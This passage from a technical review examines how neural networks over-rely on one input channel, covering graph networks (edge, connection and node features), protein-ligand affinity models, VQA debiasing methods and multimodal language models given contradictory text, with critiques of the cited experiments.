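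OSCAR only partly answers the objection of Adebayo and colleagues, because an investigator must still suspect the attribute and have labels for it, even without knowing where the cue is or what it looks like. The method would also need changes before it could compare input channels, because two channels have only two possible rankings (leaving ties aside) and every correlation would be +1 or −1. A version for graphs would have to rank individual node and edge features.

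### An order for testing

The following order starts with tests on unaltered data, which are the easiest to interpret:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns the model's confidence, its decisions or its accuracy, and on which data. A measured attribution share of 63% may be enough for a claim about confidence, but not for the others.
2. Collect real conflict examples and count how often the model follows each channel. If it almost always follows one, that channel decides conflicts, whatever the attribution shares are.
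3. If conflict examples are rare, shuffle each channel and count changed decisions as well as lost accuracy. Inspect some of the shuffled cases, and switch to plausible replacements if many are impossible.
4. If neither channel seems to matter, remove both together. A large effect suggests that each can substitute for the other.
5. Train one model on the dominant channel alone and another on both. If the second does better on held-out data, the weaker channel adds information. Training on the weaker channel alone can miss information that appears only in combination, as in the exclusive-or task.
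6. Before using an attribution to find the cue within a channel, plant cues of several strengths and include a random control. Randomise each cue at test time to confirm which models rely on it, then check that the attribution distinguishes those models from the control.
7. Test the model on data from a new source, such as another hospital or a different family of molecules, and examine the errors. This can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, and it also shows whether the link between the dominant channel and the label holds under that change.

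## Edge features, connections and node features in graph networks

A graph network may rely too heavily on its edge features, its connections or its node features, and evidence for one of these faults is not evidence for another. Many experiments do not clearly separate these faults because they delete connections, which also removes the messages that would have passed along them.

Deleting a link can make the connection itself seem informative when only the features are, as the two-channel example shows. Suppose every example is a graph with a single link, the edge signal is the feature of that link, and the node signal is the feature of the neighbour at its far end. As before, setting the edge signal to zero lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%, and setting the node signal to zero leaves it at 95%. Deleting the link removes both signals and lowers accuracy to 50%. A researcher might attribute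 all 45 points to the connection, although it is the same in every example and carries no information about the label.

Researchers can test how much a trained graph network relies on one channel by altering that channel and leaving the others unchanged. They can shuffle edge features among the existing edges, rewire the edges while each node keeps its features, or shuffle features among the nodes. Many studies instead retrain the network without a channel, which tests whether the channel is informative but not how much the original network relied on it.

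### Connections that a network should ignore

Some tasks do not need the connections at all. The mass of a molecule, for example, depends only on its atoms. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested whether graph networks learn to ignore the connections in such cases. Earlier work had found that the best model for two protein datasets was one that received no connections, but that model also had a different architecture. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. Each layer of their network computes

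$$h_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear activation function. The root weights $W_1$ act on the node's own state and the topological weights $W_2$ act on its neighbours' states. If $W_2$ is zero in every layer, the network ignores the connections. Anything it can learn without connections is therefore also available to it with them, so a loss of accuracy cannot come from a lack of capacity. The graph convolutional network lacks this option because it applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours.

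In a synthetic task, each graph had 20 randomly linked nodes with random features, and the label depended only on the sum of those features. The network was 94.5% accurate when it received the links and 97.5% when it did not. On Enzymes, a real dataset with six classes of enzyme, accuracy was 58.2% with the links and 64.2% without them. On Proteins, where the task is to recognise enzymes, the difference was only one percentage point, smaller than the variation between runs.

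Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then varied the links in the synthetic task while keeping the node features and labels the same. Accuracy differed widely between types of graph, so the network must have used the links. It was highest for regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Surprisingly, the topological weights were larger than the root weights for regular graphs too.

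#### Why gradient descent uses uninformative links

The theory explains this for a network with one linear layer that adds up the final node states. With $\deg(i)$ for the number of neighbours of node $i$, its output is

$$f = w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\,x_i$$

When the training data are linearly separable, gradient descent approaches the solution that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest total $\lVert w_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert w_2 \rVert^2$. In a regular graph with $r$ neighbours per node, the output simplifies to $(w_1 + r w_2) \cdot \sum_i x_i$, so many pairs of weights give the same predictions. Suppose the correct classifier needs $w_1 + r w_2 = v$. A network that ignores the links has $w_1 = v$ and a total of $\lVert v \rVert^2$. The smallest possible total is $\lVert v \rVert^2/(1 + r^2)$, which the network reaches when

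$$w_2 = r\,w_1$$

With five neighbours per node, using the links makes the total 26 times smaller. Gradient descent therefore favours the links even though they contain no information about the label.

This is harmless as long as all nodes have equally many neighbours, because the network then still weights all node features equally. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a network trained on enough regular graphs makes no errors on other regular graphs. In a star graph, however, every other node is linked only to the central one. After training with five neighbours per node, the network gives the centre of a 20-node star a weight of 1 + 5 × 19 = 96 and every other node a weight of 1 + 5 × 1 = 6, although the correct rule would weight them equally. As the star grows, the centre alone comes to determine the prediction. The theorem guarantees an error of at least 25% in such a case, and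 its proof implies that the error approaches 50%.

In the matching experiment, accuracy was 100% on regular graphs and on graphs with independently drawn random links, 93.2% on one set of graphs with a few highly connected nodes, and 75.9% on stars. If the features are normally distributed, as in the earlier task, the theory predicts lower accuracy with the weights above, about 66% on stars and 87% on the sparsest random graphs. The test examples may have been unusually easy to separate, in which case the experiment understates the harm.

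The network's cue is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it predicts the label on the training graphs but fails on star graphs. The cue is a sum of node features, weighted by each node's number of neighbours. The connections alone predict nothing in this task, so a test that gave a network only the connections would not reveal the shortcut.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also split the output for any graph into the output for a regular graph and a remainder that depends on how unevenly the links are distributed. The prediction is correct if the remainder is no larger than the regular part. Every correctly classified test graph met this condition, but this only weakly supports the theory, because the regular graph can be chosen afterwards and some choice satisfies the condition for almost any correct prediction.

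#### Making graphs more regular

The proposed correction adds links between nodes that have few neighbours. This lowers the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the number of neighbours divided by its mean. An edge feature distinguishes original links (1) from added ones (0.5), so no information is lost. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reduced the coefficient to 80% or 50% of its original value and tested four architectures on 11 datasets. Average performance improved in all 44 combinations, although some gains were smaller than the variation between runs. For GraphConv, the architecture given above, the results on five of the datasets were:

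| Dataset | No connections | Original graphs | More regular graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| D&D (proteins) | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| mol-hiv (molecules) | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.9 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for mol-hiv, where they are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The connections clearly help on NCI1 and mol-hiv, so removing them as a general rule would do harm. On Enzymes and D&D, all four architectures scored slightly or clearly below the network without connections, even with the more regular graphs.

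The gains do not show that the networks learned to ignore useless links, because adding links also shortens the paths that information travels, and marking them introduces an edge feature that varies. A comparison with the same number of links added at random would help separate these effects. On Proteins, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added links until every pair of nodes was linked, which fits either explanation.

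Five of the 11 datasets describe social networks whose nodes have no features, so the researchers used each node's number of neighbours as its feature. On these datasets, the network "without connections" therefore still received information about the connections, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two channels.

### Structural complexity

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, trace overfitting to the smoothing effect of message passing. Because neighbours exchange states, linked nodes become more alike. The Dirichlet energy measures the remaining differences, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and the sum runs over all links:

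$$E(H) = \sum_{(i,j)} \left\lVert \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{1 + d_i}} - \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{1 + d_j}} \right\rVert^2$$

Low energy means that states vary smoothly across the graph. Wang and colleagues argue that using more edges makes the states smoother and the training labels easier to fit. The network then depends on edge patterns that may differ in a new graph.

Wang and colleagues define structural complexity as the number of edges that effectively take part in this exchange. Their bound on the generalisation error depends on this number and on the size of the network's weights. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Because a count of edges is hard to optimise, they add a differentiable substitute to the training loss, called structure entropy regularisation. It limits the number of effective edges while keeping the benefit of smoothing,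 and they report that it improves generalisation on benchmark datasets.

A bound only limits how large the error can be, so its dependence on the number of edges does not prove that extra edges raise the actual error. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' correction improved accuracy by adding edges, which is a reason for caution. The two results are compatible if a network gives the added edges so little weight that they hardly count as effective. The tasks also differ, since Wang and colleagues study the classification of nodes within one graph, while the regularity results mostly concern whole graphs. Still, in the one-layer theory the number of neighbours does no harm if it is the same for every node, which a measure that counts edges without regard to their distribution would miss.

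### Edge features that carry real information

None of these results concerns the content of the edges. In *A Controlled in Silico Benchmark for GNN Prediction of Tissue Dynamics*, Krajnc, Comi and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which that content matters a great deal. They simulated sheets of tissue in which cells are nodes and the interfaces between them are edges. In each simulation, one interface disappears and a new one forms between two neighbouring cells. The sheet then settles into a new equilibrium, and the network must predict the new length of every interface.

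In one version of the task, the edge features gave the length of each interface before the event and marked the interface that had changed. In the other version, the networks received neither. Krajnc and colleagues trained five architectures on both versions and tuned their settings separately for each. They compared the errors with those of a simple rule that repeats the old lengths. With 1,298 training graphs, the typical errors as a multiple of that rule's error were:

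| Architecture | With edge features | Without edge features |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | 2.2 |
| PNA | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| GIN | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| PPGN | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| GAT | 1.02 | 2.9 |

No architecture trained without edge features matched the accuracy it had reached with them on only 41 training graphs. Removing edge features also changed the ranking. PNA went from level with GraphSAGE to clearly ahead of it, and PPGN, which computes states for pairs of nodes, rose from fourth to roughly tied for second. A comparison of architectures with edge features would therefore be a poor guide to their ranking without them, and vice versa.

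The drop in accuracy shows that the edge features are informative, which would justify relying on them. But the researchers withheld the marker for the changed interface along with the lengths, so the drop does not show how much of it comes from the lengths.

#### Copying the supplied lengths

A separate test gives direct evidence of a shortcut. Most interfaces far from the event hardly change, so repeating the old length is nearly correct there. Krajnc and colleagues noticed that several networks predicted real changes close to the event but repeated the old lengths further away. To check this, they raised or lowered the lengths supplied to trained networks by 0.05 at interfaces at least 14 steps from the new one, and left everything else unchanged. In all five architectures, the predictions shifted by almost the same amount as the inputs.

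Copying may be close to the best strategy for minimising the average error, but it hides weak long-range effects. It could also cause errors to accumulate when a network predicts a series of events. The switch was most common in PPGN, occurring in 70% to 96% of test predictions depending on training set size.

Removing access to the lengths worked poorly. When Krajnc and colleagues kept the raw edge features out of the final prediction layers of the message-passing networks, the copying largely stopped, but predictions far from the event became worse than copying. In PPGN, blocking one direct route for the raw inputs reduced the frequency of the switch only from 86% to 81%, probably because the network kept the lengths in its internal states.

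### Extreme activations on common bonds

Evidence from inside a network is harder to interpret. Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (*Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, 2024) examined three graph transformers, which use attention to weight the information passing between nodes and include edge features in that calculation. After training, some values in the models' attention layers were more than 1,000 times the layer's median. In ZINC, a dataset of molecules, these values occurred on single and double bonds but never on triple bonds, which make up only 0.26% of edges.

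Bini and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the networks place extreme values on uninformative edges and leave the informative ones undisturbed, rather than as over-reliance on common bond types. Their argument uses information content, which is $-\log_2 p$ for an event with probability $p$, so observing a triple bond provides about 8.6 bits.

However, those bits measure how surprising the bond type is, not how much it helps predict the network's target property. A rare bond could be irrelevant to that property, and in certain positions a common one could be decisive.

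Bini and colleagues also tested their interpretation by adding an artificial node to each molecule and linking it to every atom through two new edge types with no chemical meaning. After retraining, the extreme values moved to these edges. Single bonds were still the most frequent type, so frequency alone does not explain the move. But the new edges all meet at one node connected to the entire molecule, and this unusual position could also have caused the move.

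Adding an explicit bias term to the attention made most of the extreme values disappear, which suggests that they had been acting as a kind of learned constant. The effect on test loss was inconsistent. GraphiT's loss rose from 0.13 to 0.31 on ZINC but fell from 0.38 to 0.32 on TOX21, a toxicity dataset. None of these experiments changed the bond types in a trained network's inputs to see whether its predictions changed, so they provide little evidence of how much the networks rely on edge features.

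### When edge features help under a shift

Edge features can also make a network more accurate when conditions change. *Catch Causal Signals from Edges for Label Imbalance in Graph Classification* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) modifies causal attention learning (CAL), which tries to separate the part of a graph that determines the label from the rest. The modified version, ECAL, also uses edge features to make that separation.

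The method gives each node and edge a score between 0 and 1. The scores define the weights of a "causal" subgraph, and one minus each score defines the weights of a "trivial" subgraph. Training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{BA}}$$

The first requires the causal subgraph to predict the label. The second pushes predictions from the trivial subgraph towards equal probabilities for all classes. The third combines each causal subgraph with the trivial subgraph of a different example and still requires the correct label, so the trivial subgraph cannot help to predict it.

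Zhang and colleagues changed the proportions of the labels so that the training and test data differed. On PTC-FM, a small dataset of molecules, the results show that edge features helped only in combination with the extra losses:

| | No edge features | Edge features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| Causal attention | 42.9% | 67.1% |

The figures come from a graph convolutional network and from EGATv2, an attention network that updates its edge features in each layer. EGATv1, which uses edge features in the subgraphs in a simpler way, scored only 38.6% both with and without causal attention. On the toxicity datasets, all methods scored above 90% and the improvements were small.

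When the researchers randomly permuted edge features in mol-hiv, accuracy on the shifted data fell, and they concluded that the edge features are causal. The test shows that the network relies on these features and that they help under this particular shift. But a change in label proportions can leave the link between a cue and each label intact. For example, a bond that is common among active molecules only because of how chemists selected them would still be common among the active molecules in the test data. A shift that broke this link would be a stronger test of causality.

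This result still shows that relying less on edge features does not always improve robustness. Removing them from ECAL would have discarded information that helped on the shifted data.

### Node features and the choice of architecture

Architectures differ in how well they work without node features. Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026), in *KG-bench*, compared six of them on finding new uses for existing drugs by predicting missing links between drugs and diseases in a graph that also contains genes, biological pathways and broader categories. The networks were trained on links known in June 2021 and tested on links added to the June 2024 release of the database. The node features were sparse: each node's type, each drug's approval year and safety warnings, and each gene's type.

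| Architecture | AUC with all node features | AUC with node type only | AUC without node features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| RGCN | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GIN | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| TransformerConv | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| GAT | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The graph convolutional network (GCN) lost almost no performance without node features, and RGCN, which has separate weights for each type of link, lost little. Wei and colleagues conclude that the other four rely more on node features. It may also be that some of these architectures cannot use the connections without node features. GAT, TransformerConv and this version of GraphSAGE average over neighbours. If all nodes start with the same state, every average equals that state and the nodes remain indistinguishable. GCN scales its messages by the number of neighbours and GIN adds them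 up, so both can turn differences in the connections into different states.

This explanation is incomplete, because a network that cannot distinguish nodes should have an AUC of 0.5. GAT's AUC was 0.25, so it ranked false links above true ones in three quarters of comparisons, which is a systematic error.

Wei and colleagues also state that node type accounts for most of what node features contribute. Among the four architectures that lost the most, their figures clearly support this only for GAT, where node type alone raised the AUC from 0.25 to 0.69. For TransformerConv, node type accounted for about half of the gain. For GraphSAGE, it raised the AUC by 0.11, and the remaining features added another 0.25. For GIN, it made practically no difference.

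Their test of the connections has a more serious problem. They shuffled the links between drugs and diseases, found that all six architectures fell to chance performance, and concluded that the graph structure is crucial. But those links are also the positive examples the networks learn from, so shuffling them scrambles the training labels, which would make any network fail, whichever channel it relied on.

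Other results do suggest reliance on connections. TransformerConv tended to recommend drugs that already had many links, in some cases for more than 2,000 diseases. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the drug and the disease occurred in the training data. The same architecture fell below chance without node features, so a model can depend strongly on one channel and still have a bias that comes from another.

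### Protein–ligand affinity

All these distinctions matter in drug discovery when predicting how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. Graph networks for this task treat atoms as nodes and link atoms that are close together, both within each molecule and between the two. Binding strength depends on how the molecules interact, so an ideal network would use the links between them.

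A network can also score well by recognising a familiar ligand or protein and recalling the affinity of similar training examples. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (Scantlebury, Vost et al., 2023) cites several earlier studies in which models separated binding from non-binding molecules using the ligand alone. Such a model might rely on the ligand's atom types, which are node features, or on the links within the ligand. A network could even use the links between ligand and protein to recognise a familiar binding site.

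The standard test set, CASF-2016, makes this hard to detect. Scantlebury and colleagues found that 284 of its 285 protein-ligand complexes contain a protein with at least 90% sequence similarity to one in the usual training data, and in 273 the sequence is identical. A model could therefore score highly on this test almost entirely by recalling its training data.

InteractionGraphNet was designed to learn the interactions between the molecules. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured affinities on the usual test set, but this fell to 0.47 in a later evaluation that reduced the overlap by keeping similar binding pockets out of the training data. Scantlebury and colleagues, who quote these figures, see the fall as a sign that the network relied on biases in the data. The fall is good evidence that the network generalises poorly to new pockets, but it does not show which channel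 was responsible.

#### Training on filtered data

Scantlebury and colleagues built a network, PointVS, and removed any training complex whose protein shared more than 80% of its sequence with a test protein or whose ligand had a similarity above 0.8 to a test ligand. This reduced the affinity training set from 19,157 to 14,555 complexes. As a control, they trained PointVS on a random subset of the same size.

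| Training data for PointVS | Correlation with measured affinity |
|---|---|
| All complexes outside the test set | 0.805 |
| Random subset of the same size as the filtered set | 0.803 |
| Filtered set | 0.754 |

In the control, using less data lowered the score by almost nothing, so the loss of about 0.05 comes from removing similar examples. InteractionGraphNet lost 0.33, but the two evaluations separated the data differently, so this comparison does not show that PointVS is more robust. Scantlebury and colleagues acknowledge that their filter leaves in fairly similar complexes and that even the score of 0.754 is probably too optimistic. A stricter limit of 30% sequence identity would have left only 11,418 complexes.

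The effect also depended on the task. When PointVS had to pick the correct position of a ligand from several alternatives, filtering the training data lowered its success rate only from 70% to 68%. Many wrong positions involve the same ligand and protein as the correct one, so recognising the molecules helps little.

#### What the edge attributions add

To find out which interactions the networks used, Scantlebury and colleagues compared edge attributions with the output of PLIP, a program that identifies likely interactions from simple geometric rules. They obtained the attributions for InteractionGraphNet by bond masking, which is occlusion applied to the links between the molecules, and those for PointVS from the network's attention weights on its edges.

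In three complexes of the protein tankyrase-2, the two highest-ranked edges in PointVS matched the hydrogen bonds that PLIP identified. InteractionGraphNet's top five edges included interactions between aromatic rings in two complexes and a halogen bond in the third, but no hydrogen bonds. Across 20 complexes, the rank correlation between the scores of the ten highest-ranked protein atoms and their closeness to the ligand was 0.79 for PointVS and −0.07 for InteractionGraphNet.

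The attribution methods may partly explain this difference. When Scantlebury and colleagues applied masking to PointVS, its agreement with distance also fell. Masking one link at a time can miss reliance on links that duplicate each other. Such duplication is possible in a binding site, where an atom usually has many nearby atoms. Attention weights show how the network weights its messages, not how much the prediction depends on them.

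Comparing two versions of PointVS avoids the first problem because both use the same architecture and attribution method. Over the whole test set, the correlation for the ten highest-ranked atoms was 0.58 after training on unfiltered data and 0.79 after training on filtered data. Removing similar examples therefore seems to have changed how the network weights the links, in the direction expected if it relied less on recall.

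Scantlebury and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them definitive proof that PointVS learned important interactions. PointVS receives the coordinates of all atoms, and a network that only gave more weight to short distances would also agree with a measure of closeness. One result suggests that PointVS does more. In 152 structures of a coronavirus protein, the atom that formed a hydrogen bond in 146 ranked second in importance, behind an atom that formed one in only 40. This shows that the ranking differs from a count of contacts, but not that it is more accurate.

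A more direct test would train a second network without any links between the two molecules and compare it with the original on familiar and unfamiliar pockets. If both did equally well on familiar pockets, the original would not need the interactions to score highly there. If the original did better on unfamiliar pockets, that would be much better evidence that it had learned something general about binding.

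## Text over images in question answering and multimodal language models

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What color is the banana?". The model can often guess the answer from the question alone, which has made this task the longest-studied case of one input channel dominating another. Researchers have trained models without the images, changed how well the questions predict the answers, and tested several corrections. Such comparisons are still missing for protein–ligand networks.

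### Pairing each question with two images

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that in the widely used VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". For questions starting with "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. One cause was that the people writing the questions could see the image, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

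To build a more balanced dataset, VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 images similar to the original for each question and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The balancing was incomplete because workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% of questions the most common answer was still the same for both images.

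The researchers compared a question-only model with MCB, which had won a 2016 competition on this task:

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, similar size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

Goyal and colleagues say MCB's drop on the balanced test data confirms that it had exploited typical answers. The question-only model lost about as much, so the advantage of seeing the image stayed at 12 to 13 points. Training on balanced data of similar size raised this advantage to 14.6 points, and training on the full dataset raised it to 16.1. Better data therefore made the model use images only modestly more.

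### Changing the answer frequencies

Giving typical answers still helped on VQA v2, because the same answers were typical in training and testing. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by dividing the data differently to create VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions with the same type (the first few words, such as "What color is the") and the same answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the first version, which uses the original VQA data, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most frequent in testing. The second version uses the questions from VQA v2.

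The question-only model scored 43.0% on VQA v2 but 16.0% on VQA-CP v2. MCB's score fell from 59.7% to 36.3% between the same two datasets, so its reliance on the question was a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term.

Part of the drop may occur because fewer examples in the new training set require the model to use the image. The two images paired with a question in VQA v2 have different answers, so they belong to different groups, and the new split can separate them. As in the experiment with the two crescents, a network that can fit the training data with one channel has little error left from which to learn to use the other.

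### Training beside a question-only model

One family of corrections uses a second model that sees only the question. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train this model to predict the answer from the question type. They then train the main model as part of a pair. If $p$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the main model and the question-only model give to each answer, the combined prediction is

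$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

The loss depends on $\hat{p}$, but training changes only the main model. When the question is enough to predict the answer, $b$ already makes $\hat{p}$ nearly correct, and the main model receives little gradient. It learns mostly from examples that the question-only model gets wrong. The method thus deliberately uses the shared error term that otherwise limits learning from the weaker channel. At test time, the main model predicts the answer alone.

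In the two-channel example, let the edge signal stand for the question and the node signal for the image. The edge-only model contributes log-odds of 2.94 in favour of the edge signal. The loss is lowest when the combined log-odds match those of the best predictor, so the main model must supply the remaining 1.73 in favour of the node signal. Used alone, the main model is 85% accurate both in distribution and under shift, which is 10 percentage points lower than ordinary training in distribution and 35 points higher under shift. The researcher must know in advance which channel to distrust.

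This result requires the two signals' errors to be independent given the label. Clark and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real datasets, and on VQA-CP v2 the method raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. In a synthetic language task, the method went wrong because the main model learned to recognise cases in which the added cue was unreliable and compensated for the cue-only model's errors there. It gave the class indicated by the cue a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given 33%.

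Their improved version, learned mixing, lets the main model decide how much weight the question-only prediction gets in each case:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \ln\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned weight vector. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose to 48.7%. But the main model can set $g$ close to zero and learn the shortcut itself. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of $\text{softmax}(g \log b)$, which favours larger values of $g$. Accuracy rose to 52.1%. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set because they had no other shifted data, and they acknowledge that this weakens the result.

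A large $g$ has its own risk, as the two-channel example shows. If $g$ is the same for all inputs, the main model contributes $2.94(1-g)$ in favour of the edge signal and 1.73 in favour of the node signal. The combined prediction and the loss are the same for every $g$. When $g$ is between 0.41 and 1.59, the main model follows the node signal if the two signals conflict. Above 1.59, it always predicts the opposite of the edge signal, so its accuracy is 5% in distribution and 50% under the usual shift. But it would score 95% on a test set where the edge signal is right in only 5% of cases, even though the node signal never determines its answer.

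Clark and colleagues report $g$ for eight questions from VQA-CP. The penalty raised it in every case, for example from 0.06 to 2.93 for a question about food in a box. Inverting typical answers is a strategy that improves scores on VQA-CP, but these increases do not prove that their model did so, because $g$ varies between questions and a weak question-only prediction can be given a large weight without harm.

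### How inverted answers score well on VQA-CP

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) noticed that the answer frequencies for each question type in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. For yes/no questions, this follows from how Agrawal and colleagues split the data. If all the "yes" answers for a question type are in the training set, most test answers for that type are "no".

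To show how much this reveals, Teney and colleagues built a method that ignores the image and everything in the question except its type. It picks a random answer, favouring answers that were rare for that type in training. They also trained a model on extra copies of the questions with random images, lowering the score of the correct answer for those copies. The last column gives overall accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution:

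| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Training with random images | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

In one comparison, random guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. A model trained with random images scored 55.4% on the whole test set, higher than any published method, but its accuracy on questions with other types of answer hardly changed.

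Researchers usually checked in-distribution accuracy by retraining their models on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and a model has less imbalance to invert. This check understated the loss in accuracy from training with random images, which was 2.7 points on VQA v2 but 10.5 on held-out data from VQA-CP.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), another method with a question-only model, shows the same pattern. It multiplies the main model's scores by a mask computed from the question. In the paper's example, the mask for a question about the colour of a banana favours "yellow". The mask reduces the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 if the banana is yellow and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 if it is green, so training concentrates on the green bananas. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.5% to 47.1%. On yes/no questions it rose from 42.9% to 68.7%, but on questions with other answers it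 stayed at 43.2%. The model's attention matched human attention maps hardly better than before (a rank correlation of 0.443 against 0.431).

Teney and colleagues' result undermines overall accuracy on VQA-CP as evidence that a model uses images, but it does not show that every correction fails. Gains on questions in the "other" category are more credible, because these questions have too many possible answers for inversion to work. When models were trained and tested on these questions alone, a mild form of random-image training gained 2.0 points under shift and lost 2.3 in distribution. An earlier method called unshuffling gained 4.7 points under shift and lost 0.8 in distribution. These gains are real but much smaller than the gains in overall accuracy.

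### Directing a model to the right part of the image

Other corrections build attribution into training. HINT and SCR use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer's score is to each image region. They penalise the model when this sensitivity does not match the regions people consider important. Both improved accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant and random image regions. HINT scored 48.2% with relevant regions, 48.0% with irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. SCR scored 49.1%, 49.2% and about 49.1%, respectively. The model without either method scored 40.1%.

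Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods work by making the model fit the training data less well, which weakens the learned link between question types and typical answers. Training accuracy fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. To test this explanation, they added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including correct ones, towards zero. Applying it to just 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

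This is strong evidence that the gains on VQA-CP did not depend on showing the model the right regions. Training with the right regions slightly improved attribution but not accuracy. Models trained this way were more likely than the others to base correct answers on relevant parts of the image, although only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's met the researchers' criterion.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that really used the image would improve on both the training and test data. This criterion is too strict, because avoiding a shortcut can lower training accuracy, as it does for the node-only model in the two-channel example.

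Later work supports the general approach. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) train models to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain without them, be unaffected by changes elsewhere, and have attributions that match human judgements. This combination improved accuracy both in distribution and under shift. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the image features these models receive often lack the information needed to answer the question. Directing a model to a region cannot help if the features for that region do not describe the object there. When Reich and Schultz corrected this problem, the methods were much more effective.

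These replies show that training with relevant regions can help, but they do not explain why training with irrelevant ones helped equally. Ying and colleagues also found that measures of whether a model is right for the right reasons did not predict accuracy under distribution shift once they controlled for in-distribution accuracy. A better attribution score is therefore not enough to show that a correction has worked.

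### Contradictory text in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models connect an image encoder to a large language model trained mostly on text. Researchers designed MM-SHAP and the perceptual score to measure how much earlier models relied on each input channel, but recent studies often use conflict examples, in which the accompanying text contradicts the image.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, used GPT-4o to write two short texts for each question, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting a wrong answer. A warning in the prompt told the models that the text might contain errors. The researchers considered questions to which a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. Given both, it chose the text answer with frequency $p_{\text{txt}}$ and the image answer with frequency $p_{\text{img}}$. The text preference ratio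 is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

The results for five of the ten models, all from 2024, on questions from VQA v2 were:

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with contradictory text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
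| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text", a description that fits the LLaVA models but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy did not fall. The preference for text also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet's ratio was 3.2% on document questions and 29.1% on mathematical problems with figures.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B have similar ratios, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost only 8. Many of Qwen2-VL-7B's errors therefore probably matched neither. Conflict test results should include accuracy as well as the ratio.

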